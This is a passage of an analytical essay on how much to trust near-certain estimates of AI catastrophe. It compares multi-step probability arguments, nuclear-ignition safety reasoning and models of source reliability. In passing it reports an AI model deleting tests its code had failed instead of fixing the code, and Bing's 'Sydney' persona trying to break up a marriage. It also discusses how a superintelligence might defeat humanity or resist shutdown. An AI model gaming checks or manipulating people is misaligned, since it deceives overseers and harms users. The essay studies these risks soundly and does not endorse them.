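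The philosopher David Thorstad would start with a much lower probability. Thorstad (2025) argues in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that strong claims about the long-term future should have a trivially small probability until somebody provides evidence for them, because people can invent endless claims of this sort and most of them are incompatible with one another. For example, he would put the probability that everyone will have to listen to Christmas carols for ever below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He objects to writers who assign a favourite claim a 1% probability without new evidence and then build arguments on it. He also thinks there is little support for the claim that AI poses a significant near-term threat to human existence. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the writers he criticises, replied that his own 1% was only an illustration. He added that the carol scenario is far less credible than the claim he had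 been defending, that the risk of extinction is high now but will later fall.

Thorstad is right that a fallback needs reasons. But an AI catastrophe is a much less specific event than endless carols, since many different sequences of events would count as one. A dismisser with a fallback of 0.01% must also explain why the median AI researcher, at 10%, is badly wrong. A fallback of 30% needs defending too, since it is higher than most researchers' answers. For a listener with no better information, the median is a reasonable fallback.

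Critics of Ord and colleagues worried that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way a dropped pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. That answer doesn't work for superintelligence, because researchers have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, however likely or unlikely those may be.

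### Five steps to 2.6%

An argument with several steps can fail at any of them. Bentham's Bulldog used this against Yudkowsky and Soares when he multiplied five probabilities to reach his estimate of 2.6%:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity builds superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to make them safe | 30% | 27% |
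| Better methods also fail | 30% | 8.1% |
| Nobody shuts them down after a near miss | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI can defeat humanity | 80% | 2.6% |

The result covers only AI that acts against its makers' wishes. According to Harms, the Bulldog adds about 8% for catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

The Bulldog observes that five steps at 90% each give only 59% overall, and that five at 80% give about a third. For the total to reach 99%, each step must be about 99.8% likely, and for 99.9%, about 99.98%. Very low numbers are much easier to reach. Someone who gave each step 16%, which doesn't sound extreme, would arrive at LeCun's 0.01%.

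### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this method goes wrong so often that he named the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. He makes three criticisms, which the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). People fail to give each step the probability it would have if all the earlier steps had happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make anything look unlikely.

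The example of the stranger with two ordinary coins and one two-headed coin shows how large the first error can be. If he picks a coin at random and tosses it ten times, the chance of heads on each toss is two thirds. Multiplying the chances for all ten tosses gives a 1.7% chance of ten heads in a row. The true answer is about 33%, because a third of the time he picks the two-headed coin, which always lands heads.

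Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. If Trump got through the first four, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed at the start, just as a coin that has landed heads four times is probably the trick coin.

Harms shows that the error can also make disaster look likely. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year like 2093 that they know nothing about. The chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of doom. But people who reached 2093 in this story would have lived with superintelligence for 67 years. That would be strong evidence that it was safe, so their chance of surviving one more year should be well above 99%.

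The Bulldog knew of the fallacy and denied committing it. He replied that at each step he was already assuming the earlier protections had failed. He argued that if Trump passed the first three stages, he would very likely pass the rest, but a misaligned AI that nobody had shut down still might not be able to kill everyone. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting that every step in a long argument has to hold.

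Harms answers that the Bulldog states the condition but doesn't apply it. By the Bulldog's third step, ordinary training has already failed. Yet the Bulldog's reasons for expecting better methods to work include steering the AI with reinforcement learning (rewarding behaviour that its makers want) and training it in many environments. These are much of what the second step assumed had failed, so Harms is right about the overlap. If the chance that better methods also fail is 70% instead of 30%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6%. If repeated failure also suggests that people would react badly to a near miss, and the chance that nobody shuts the AI down is 60%, the total rises further, to 9%.

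Part of this exchange was a misunderstanding about "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which is training guided by people's ratings. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the forum version of Harms's reply, a reader suggested that the Bulldog had used the term for current safety training in general. Harms admitted that he had read it too narrowly. This weakens his attack on the second step but increases that step's overlap with the third, because more methods must already have failed before the third step applies.

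Harms also names routes to disaster that the five steps leave out. A single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if most systems were safe, or people might gradually lose influence without any AI attacking them. He would replace the five steps with two: humanity might never build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if humanity does build it, things might still turn out well.

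Harms says that if somebody builds superintelligence, anyone who puts the probability of doom below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. The Bulldog's figures imply a probability of about 3%, whether a shutdown after a near miss counts as surviving superintelligence or as not building it. With no chance of a shutdown, the probability would be 7.2%, so he falls below Harms's 5% threshold only because he expects people to shut the AI down.

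### Whether to estimate in steps at all

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman, who had estimated the probability that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work by dividing the question into stages. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as noted in a footnote, and that he knew of no other serious route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

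He concedes that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. His first version also had so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons. He still defends the method because it makes people think about each step, and because businesses use it successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy something.

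A business can correct its estimates by counting how many people get through each stage, but there is no such data on how often humanity shuts down a superintelligence after a near miss. The probability obtained by multiplying the stages therefore deserves less trust than a sales forecast. The method still helps to show where two people disagree, as it did for Harms and the Bulldog.

### Too many roads to doom

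The opposite of the multiple stage fallacy is to list separate routes to disaster until it looks inevitable. With n independent routes, each with probability p, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten routes at 20% each give 89%, and 31 give 99.9%. Twenty far-fetched routes at 5% each give 64%, even if the author chose 5% only because anything smaller felt too confident.

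Yudkowsky's criticisms also apply here. If humanity has escaped nine of the routes, people are probably better at controlling AI than the author thought, so the tenth is less dangerous. One good safeguard may also close several routes. If all ten routes depended on the same question, such as whether AI will develop dangerous goals of its own, their combined probability could be as low as 20%.

Harms runs into this problem when he attacks the Bulldog's fourth step. He says a shutdown can save humanity only if the AI is frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. Multiplying probabilities as the Bulldog does, he points out that five steps at 80% each give only about one in three, and he calls the Bulldog's 60% "insanely overconfident". But people who had noticed the danger, united and won would find a ban much easier to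 agree on than people do today. Multiplying five separate 80% chances ignores this, which is the first error on Yudkowsky's list.

Harms gives good reasons to think that 2.6% is too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but those reasons don't bring the figure anywhere near 95%. To justify 95%, he would need separate reasons to think that almost every step is close to certain.

An alarmist can avoid multiplying five doubtful steps by arguing that they are one step. The argument would be that a machine much more intelligent than its makers could get past the training, the tests and any attempt to shut it down, all for the same reason. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on a single claim, and doubt about that claim would limit how high the estimate could go. Someone who thinks the claim has an 80% chance of being right, and would put the chance of doom at 10% if it were wrong,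 should put the overall chance at no more than 82%. Applying the same 80% and 10% to the Bulldog's reasoning raises his 2.6% to about 4%.

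## When an argument can justify near-certainty about something that has never happened

People can justifiably become nearly certain of some claims in seconds. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Xu gives the example of learning his name. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu, so before he introduces himself, a stranger should put the odds that this is his name at about 1 to 1,000,000. After he does, he guesses, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". That shift implies that hearing his name had a Bayes factor of about 20 million. Moving from the median researcher's 10% chance of AI catastrophe to 99% requires a Bayes factor of only 891.

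Xu thinks the same is true of reading on Wikipedia that a city is a country's capital, or hearing someone say they can juggle. He suspects that working through Bayes' theorem explicitly pulls people towards middling probabilities. A reader of his who works in data science agrees that people are tempted to round strong evidence down to odds that sound reasonable. So a figure of 99.9% isn't suspicious merely because reaching it takes strong evidence. But one can doubt whether anyone could have evidence about AI catastrophe as strong as hearing someone say their name.

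### Why a forecast is harder to learn than a name

When a man introduces himself as Mark Xu, that is strong evidence that this is his name, because people with other names almost never say it. If he had said "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister, his listeners might have suspected a joke. Another reader of Xu's essay gives this example and explains it with the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are unlikely and claims that are "fishy". Suppose one person in a million has each name, and one stranger in ten million would falsely claim to be Mark Xu, but one in a hundred thousand would falsely claim to be Lee Kuan Yew. The odds that the man is telling the truth are then 10 to 1 if he says Xu and 1 to 10 if he says Lee.

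In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay, someone asks a man whether he is evil, and he says no. Kind and evil people both say no, so his answer has a Bayes factor below 2.

Much of the public evidence about AI catastrophe resembles that answer. Thoughtful people would probably have written alarming books about superintelligence even if it were going to be harmless, because the analogies they use would be available anyway. And if it were going to kill everyone, today's chatbots would probably still be mostly harmless, because they are too weak to do much damage. Persuasive books and harmless chatbots are both evidence, but much weaker evidence than a stranger's name.

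Marcello Herreshoff, who also commented on the essay, points out that some kinds of evidence can raise confidence only so far. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, nobody could become more than 99.9% sure of a stranger's name by inspecting his licence. Herreshoff concludes that it is often easy to raise a wild idea to a serious possibility, but much harder to get from there to near-certainty. Xu's example stops at odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. Reaching 99.9% would take a further factor of 50, and hearing Xu repeat his name would not provide that, since an impostor would repeat it too.

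Doubt about whether an argument is sound sets the same kind of ceiling on p(doom). Raising that ceiling requires a different kind of check, because repeating the same one won't raise it.

### What near-certainty requires

An argument can support a probability like 99.9% only if equally convincing arguments almost never have false conclusions. Four conditions make that more likely.

An argument can justify near-certainty about something that has never happened if it rests on a tested theory that covers the case. The total solar eclipse of September 2090 has never happened, but astronomers can predict it confidently because they have used the same theory to predict many others correctly. The theory must have passed its tests in circumstances like those of the new case, since a theory that works for falling stones may not work for falling feathers.

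Another is independent support, which Giddings and Mangano tried to provide with their three arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider.

The outcome also should not depend much on details. One can test this by giving each uncertain assumption the least favourable value that anyone could reasonably defend. If the conclusion still holds, a mistake about any of those details matters much less.

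Finally, people who know enough to find a flaw in the argument, and have some reason to look for one, should have tried hard to refute it and failed. Otherwise, the argument may have survived only because nobody competent has tested it.

An argument's unusual strength on one condition can make up for its weakness on another. Some claims, such as that Bob's lottery ticket will lose, need very little support. The conditions matter most when there is a serious case for more than one answer.

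### Two predictions about nuclear explosions

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, his colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and said he had never believed the idea. Teller later studied the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their 1946 conclusion that the air would always lose more energy by radiation than it gained from the reactions.

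The physicists reasoned that such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Hot nuclei pass much of their energy to electrons, which radiate it, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate that they thought exaggerated the danger, and the losses were still larger than the gains.

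The margin became thin at extreme temperatures, where the losses were less than three times the gains. But to reach such temperatures, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across. They calculated that this would have taken over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, burned with perfect efficiency. In a ball of that size, the electrons would have lost further energy by colliding with light.

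This argument meets all four conditions fairly well. It rested on well-tested physics and several reasons why the fire would go out, and its conclusion held even under assumptions chosen to make the danger look worse. The man who had raised the alarm helped show that it was false. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains.

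Although the three physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible on the first page of their 1946 report, they recommended further work on the last page because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The yield prediction for the Castle Bravo test left out a lithium reaction and was far too low. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the lab's scientists expected 6 to 7 megatons, less than half the actual yield, from a device that used a new kind of fuel. They understood nuclear physics better than they had in 1946, but nobody had tested their model on this fuel, and the yield depended on exactly how the fuel would behave.

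But the designers had not been near-certain of their estimate. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, reject the story that the yield surprised everyone. The scientists running the test had asked the designers to calculate a maximum yield as well, and the actual 15 megatons was within it. The organisers used the maximum to protect people and the most probable yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away to allow for more than 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

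The organisers had allowed for a larger explosion, but fallout still reached inhabited islands and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet say this would have happened even if the bomb had performed as designed, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud don't depend strongly on the yield.

An error like Bravo's would not have overturned the conclusion that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Burning a thousand tonnes of fissile material completely would release at least 17,000 megatons, over a thousand times Bravo's yield, so physicists could be wrong about a bomb's yield by a factor of two and still be right about the atmosphere. A near-certain claim about AI needs a similar margin, so that being wrong about how quickly AI improves, or how well safety training works, wouldn't change the conclusion.

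### The "easy calls" of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares think they have such a margin. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or exactly how it would kill people, but that it is an "easy call" that everyone would die. Everyone knows that an ice cube in a hot drink will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, almost anyone who plays against a chess program like Stockfish can predict that they will lose, even though nobody can predict its every move.

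Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That estimate places Yudkowsky among the near-certain. It implies odds of 199 to 1, about ten times the odds implied by the 95% that lists give as his lower limit.

The ice cube example shows that an outcome can be predictable when its details aren't, but it doesn't show that AI catastrophe is such an outcome. An ice cube melts because of the average behaviour of a huge number of molecules, which physicists have tested thoroughly. Booch's comparison with the oxygen in his room relies on the same physics. We can use the laws of heat to predict that ice will melt in a hot drink and that oxygen won't gather in a corner, but nobody has derived a conclusion about superintelligence from them. Both comparisons therefore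 express confidence about AI without adding evidence.

The chess example is better, because it concerns a contest between people and a more capable machine. Stockfish has a proven record, and it wins whatever opening the human chooses. But it starts with forces equal to its opponent's. If it had only its king left, a competent amateur with a king, a queen and a rook would win.

Kraus considers three questions unsettled, including whether a superintelligence would start from a strong or a weak position. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could protect their models better against theft, laboratories could make it harder to produce a dangerous virus, and cheap AI systems could monitor the more capable ones. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, might also resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other agents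 on humanity's side, and that machines could think thousands of times faster than people. They compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

The chess example strongly supports Yudkowsky and Soares for a system vastly more capable than all of humanity, but much less for the first systems to surpass people slightly. It also doesn't show that there would be a conflict, because Stockfish's programmers gave it the task of beating its opponent. That raises another of Kraus's questions, how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend.

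Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an AI the goals its developers intend is extremely hard, because engineers "grow" modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers and tell what the system will do in a new situation. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up wanting things like ice cream. In the same way, an AI that behaves helpfully in training might want something strange.

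Kraus answers that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, examine the results and set new tests. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem with building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, where small mistakes can be fatal. Kraus thinks these comparisons are informative but inconclusive, because critics can find other comparisons. For example, nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas the forerunners of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

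Collier, in *More Was Possible*, adds that today's systems learn from human writing, and that their bad behaviour has not looked very alien. "Sydney", an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up Roose's marriage and then flew into a jealous rage. By September 2025, when Collier was writing, such openly hostile behaviour had become very rare in ChatGPT. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that techniques which worked on a 2023 chatbot may not work on far more capable and independent systems. The improvement is therefore some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but it comes from systems unlike the ones they fear.

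### Whether humanity gets only one try

Many difficult technologies became safe because engineers learned from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making a superintelligence safe is almost hopeless, not just difficult, because nobody will survive a failure and humanity will therefore have only one real attempt.

Collier thinks this depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI below human ability to AI far above it. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. But she says the book gives a fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends the idea. Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of her review, said his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

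People who agree with him compare developing AI to a city raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, it will at some point be strong enough to burn the city, and what its keepers learned when it was small has to work the first time. If two dozen things change between AI systems too weak to take over and those strong enough to, researchers might notice half of them in weaker systems and foresee half of the rest, but six would still surprise them.

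This shows that gradual progress doesn't remove the risk, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. If each of the six surprises had an independent 50% chance of being fatal, the chance of disaster would be 98%. At 5% each, it would be 26%. Critics point out that things often work in places where nobody has tested them. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Nobody knows yet whether methods for controlling AI will work as reliably in untested conditions, and Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp break.

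The record so far is evidence against the most abrupt version of a takeoff. According to Collier, Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the ability of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but AI has spent years in that range. A jump could still come later, if AI systems take over the research that improves them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to automate AI research, and slow progress before that point is only weak evidence about what would happen after it.

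### Doom for many reasons, or by default

Some alarmists call doom "overdetermined", meaning that there are several reasons to expect it, each sufficient on its own. Yampolskiy argued this way when he added nines to his probability. If the reasons are independent, this is the best way to justify a very high probability, as it was for the physicists who had several reasons to think the air wouldn't burn.

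Collier's history of the doom argument raises a doubt about its proponents' near-certainty. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, and he expected its values to change drastically as it improved itself. Engineers instead grow AI through training, and he and Soares now cite this as a reason to expect alien values. Collier suspects that they accept evidence selectively, because the core of their position has not changed.

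They could fairly reply that a conclusion that holds for both kinds of AI is robust. But if doom is equally likely whether engineers write AI or grow it, learning that they grow it has a Bayes factor of 1 and supports neither side. The confidence must then come from a more general claim about superintelligence, which leaves one reason instead of two. If growing AI does make doom more likely, Yudkowsky should have been less confident in 2006, when he expected programmers to write it.

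A different argument starts from ignorance. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of the solar system's atoms include living people, so someone with no idea what a superintelligence would do might be nearly certain that it would produce an arrangement without us.

Counting possibilities doesn't show how probable they are. Hardly any arrangements of atoms include a laptop, but factories make laptops reliably because people steer the process. Suppose that only one in a billion possible sets of goals for a superintelligence would let humanity survive. If training picked goals at random, doom would be practically certain. If training produced a set that let humanity survive nine times out of ten, the chance of doom would be 10%, even with the same number of possible goals. Someone who thought these two accounts of training equally likely should put the chance of doom at about 55%.

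Ignorance about the process therefore doesn't justify a probability near 100%. To justify one, an alarmist needs positive evidence that training hardly steers a system's goals, so the argument again depends on Kraus's question of how hard alignment is.

### What the dismissers argue

Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that software is mathematics that people own and control, and that it doesn't want anything because it isn't alive and didn't evolve to fight for survival. If he is right, it makes no sense to argue about how likely AI is to make that decision.

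Andreessen may be right about consciousness, but that wouldn't make his estimate of zero correct, because an AI needn't be alive or have feelings to pursue a goal. Kraus explains that Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. It defends its pieces, sets traps and takes advantage of mistakes, all without having desires. Companies are also trying to build agents that pursue goals with less supervision, because such agents would be useful and profitable.

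LeCun argues more carefully that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can build intelligent machines without it. He is right that intelligence doesn't have to come with that urge, and this is a good objection to anyone who thinks it must.

A machine with no urge to dominate can still do harm in pursuit of some other goal. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen because keeping it usually helps to win, even though protecting the queen is not its goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would similarly help with almost any large task. In a small example from 2025, programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet sometimes deleted the tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. Someone who dismisses the risk can fairly answer that the programmers noticed and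 that the damage was trivial.

LeCun's argument is also much too weak to justify his estimate that the risk is below 0.01%. Even if it shows that engineers can build a safe machine, it doesn't show that everyone who builds one will succeed reliably enough. Suppose companies and governments build 1,000 different systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, with independent risks. The average risk per system would have to be below one in ten million to keep the total risk below 0.01%.

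Other dismissers say current methods can't produce AI capable of a catastrophe. LeCun has long argued that language models, the technology behind chatbots, won't reach human-level intelligence. Evidence since 2025 has weakened confident claims about what AI can't do. For example, superforecasters had thought AI's gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad very unlikely. The results don't refute LeCun, because solving olympiad problems is very different from taking over the world, but they do show how unreliable claims about AI's limits have been.

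Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, people can invent other methods, and he is trying to develop one that would overcome those limits. A limit on current methods would therefore be a reason to expect any catastrophe to come later, not to put its probability at almost zero for good. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also seemed unattainable until someone built them, and that no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than people.

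Kraus thinks 99.5% is premature, but he also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. His third question, about what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, may help the sceptics most. Job losses, scams or terrorist attacks involving AI could alarm the public and lead to strict laws, and researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. He finds it implausible that, in the book's fictional takeover, a company does no real safety testing on a machine that can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. But governments and companies might respond badly or too late, so the possibility of a good response lowers the probability of catastrophe without making it tiny.

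### How the two sides compare

The table applies the four conditions to the nuclear predictions and to both claims about AI.

| Condition | The air will not ignite | Bravo will yield 6 to 7 megatons | Superintelligence will kill everyone | AI will not cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tested theory covers the case | Yes | Partly, because the fuel was new | No | No |
| There are independent lines of support | Yes | Not enough to catch the error | Several, but most share premises | Yes, though one failure could undermine several |
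| Details hardly matter | Yes | No | Only if the AI is vastly superior and hostile | No |
| Serious attempts at refutation have failed | Yes | No, the test refuted it | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Having several independent reasons helps dismissers more, because only one of their reasons needs to hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will never pursue harmful goals, an 80% chance that it will never become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance that people would stop it in time. If these are independent, the chance that all three protections fail is 0.8%, which is low enough to count as near-certainty. Without the claim about capability, which is the hardest of the three to defend over a century, the chance rises to 4%. The protections are also likely to fail together, since an unexpectedly capable AI would be harder to stop.

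Neither side has a theory like the one physicists used for the atmosphere. To build one, researchers would have to predict what goals a new AI system will have before they train it, and be right repeatedly as the systems become more capable. Success would support dismissers if the systems usually had the intended goals, and alarmists if they usually didn't.

Both sides can defend near-certainty about narrower claims. An AI far more capable than all of humanity, with goals that conflict with ours and nothing to restrain it, would almost certainly defeat us. AI will almost certainly not kill every human being next month, because that would be extremely difficult even for someone who was trying. Yampolskiy and LeCun give their numbers for much broader claims, which also depend on what people build, how well they train it and what they do when something goes wrong.

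## What a near-certain number says about the person who states it

The public arguments about AI catastrophe don't justify a figure as extreme as 99.9% or 0.01%, so a listener might conclude that anyone who gives one is a poor judge of how certain to be. That conclusion is less reasonable the more often good judges also sound certain.

### From the number to the person

Suppose 1,000 people speak publicly on some subject. Of these, 300 are overprecise, meaning too sure that their beliefs are accurate, and 700 are careful. On hard questions, the overprecise people claim near-certainty 20% of the time and the careful ones 2% of the time. If all of them answer a hard question, 60 overprecise people and 14 careful ones will claim near-certainty. The chance that a near-certain source is overprecise is therefore 60 in 74, or about 81%, up from 30% before the source answered.

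On an easier question, such as whether there will be an eclipse on a given date, careful people are often near-certain too. Suppose 50% of careful people are near-certain, compared with 60% of overprecise people. The near-certain group then consists of 180 overprecise people and 350 careful ones, so only about 34% of the group is overprecise. A near-certain answer has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of overprecision on the hard question and 1.2 on the easy one.

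These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI catastrophe, but surveys provide a rough check. The rates for the hard question would make only 7% of all sources near-certain, yet a quarter of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less. If 20% of careful researchers and 40% of overprecise ones gave such answers, the total would be 26%, close to the survey's figure. A researcher who gave such an answer would then have a 46% chance of being overprecise. Other pairs of rates would fit the survey just as well, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

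A moderate number hardly makes a source more credible. On the hard question, 240 of the 926 people who don't claim near-certainty are overprecise, so hearing someone say "30%" lowers the chance that they are overprecise only from 30% to 26%. An 81% chance that an alarmist is overprecise also doesn't mean an 81% chance that AI is safe, because the alarmist could be too sure of something that is true.

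Some people don't mean their numbers as estimates. According to a complaint on the If Anyone Builds It website, many people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards. Someone who says 99.9% for emphasis, or to show which side they are on, may still be good at judging their own certainty. In that case, a listener should ignore the exact figure but can't infer much from it about the speaker's judgement.

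### Distrusting people for disagreeing

A listener can easily confuse being too sure with being on the other side. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which this happens. A reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. Let h be the probability the listener gives a claim before hearing it, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. After hearing the claim, the listener's trust in the source becomes

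r′ = h × r / [h × r + a × (1 − r)]

If a is ½, a listener's trust rises when she already thought the claim more likely than not, and falls when she thought it less likely. For example, one listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and starts with 70% trust in everyone. Her trust falls to 32% in an alarmist who tells her catastrophe is coming, and rises to 81% in a dismisser who tells her it isn't. A second listener has the same initial trust but puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, so she ends up with 81% trust in the alarmist and 32% in the dismisser. The two listeners now disagree about whom to trust as well as about AI, although neither has learned whether anybody was right.

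Real people do something similar. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim from each. One source, a nurse, recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.5 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, the rise was about the same, but the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

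In a further experiment, with 416 people, the source made two claims. The second was always about something the participants had no opinion on, such as whether an invented drug prevents heart attacks. They found this second claim less convincing, by 0.6 points out of 10, if the first had been surprising instead of expected, even though nobody had told them that the first was false. The sources in these experiments didn't say how sure they were, so the results show that people mark down surprising claims, but not that they mark down certainty.

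Collins and colleagues warn that this habit can split a society into hostile camps, because each side keeps finding new reasons to distrust the other. In the AI debate, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023, said that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. He was judging people by the direction in which they disagreed with him. Karnofsky's rule of thumb is to reject answers below 10% and above 90%, which is instead a test of how sure people are.

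Distrusting people who disagree seems to do little to make a listener's beliefs more accurate. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each heard ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. Listeners who adjusted their trust according to their own opinions were hardly more accurate in the end than listeners who never adjusted it, and if they began by mildly trusting a source who always lied, they kept trusting that source. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, had already found much the same result with a rival model. The listeners lacked a record of which earlier reports had proved true, and nobody has such a record for predictions of AI catastrophe.

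The calculation with 1,000 sources avoids part of this problem because it considers how sure a source is and ignores which side it takes. But the listener's own opinion can still influence the rate they assume for careful people. Someone who already expects doom will think careful people ought to be near-certain of it, and so will hardly discount an alarmist. It is safer to choose the rate before hearing the answer, by asking how often questions of this kind have evidence strong enough to justify near-certainty.

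### What to trust less

A listener who decides that a source is probably overprecise should reduce their trust in the source's number more than in its other statements, because overprecision is an error in the number.

Readers should discount the direction of the number much less than the number itself. An overprecise alarmist may still have good reasons to think catastrophe more likely than other people do, just as the surest answers in the quiz experiments were right most often. Some listeners go beyond discounting and treat a distrusted source's claim as evidence for the opposite. When Collins and colleagues attributed claims to unreliable sources, such as a drug addict recommending valium for a cough, participants found the claims less convincing than before anyone had made them. That reaction makes sense only if the source is wrong more often than chance, and being too sure doesn't make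 anyone wrong that often.

A listener has no need to discount an argument she can check for herself. LeCun's point that a machine can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone would be just as good if a moderate made it. But most arguments also contain facts that the listener has to take on trust. Collins and colleagues distinguish between offering one's own judgement as evidence and passing evidence on. A doctor who says "you have this disease" is offering her judgement, while one who says "your blood test came back positive" is reporting a result, and the patient needs to know only whether she reports it faithfully.

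Small doubts about whether someone reports evidence faithfully can have large effects. Suppose a safety test would give an alarming result 80% of the time if a system is dangerous and 4% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result then has a Bayes factor of 20. If there is a 10% chance that the person describing the test would report an alarming result regardless of the outcome, the factor drops to 6. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009, *Argument Content and Argument Source*) found the same kind of interaction between evidence and source when people judged recommendations for an invented sports drink. A trustworthy source made facts and figures more persuasive than they would have been if people had simply added the strength of the argument to the credibility of the source.

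However, a near-certain number is only weak evidence that someone reports facts unfaithfully, because overprecision isn't dishonesty. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Sempere defends a broader discount, which he calls "updating on virtue". He gives less weight to the arguments of people who seem to care more about persuading than about being right. He does this because of what he saw at a camp that taught young people to reason better, where he thought the organisers isolated participants from their normal lives and so made them more receptive to worrying about AI. He says others may not have the same reason, and he worries that he may have made himself unable to learn from anyone's arguments. That drawback is serious, because a listener who discounts arguments based on who makes them can miss the one that would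 have shown her she was wrong.

In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the listener has a single level of trust for each source, so a drop in trust affects every later claim the source makes. If the source made a claim she had no opinion about, she would give it an 85% chance of being true with 70% trust and a 66% chance with 32% trust. People are rarely equally reliable on every subject, and an AI researcher who is overprecise about the next century may be well calibrated about next month's experiments. The drop in trust should therefore apply mainly to similar claims, such as the researcher's predictions about jobs or wars in the 2050s.

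### Shrinking the number

One simple way to discount a probability is to take the square root of its odds, which halves its log-odds. A probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes odds of about 10 to 1, or about 91%. This method is the reverse of extremizing, which raises odds to a power greater than 1.
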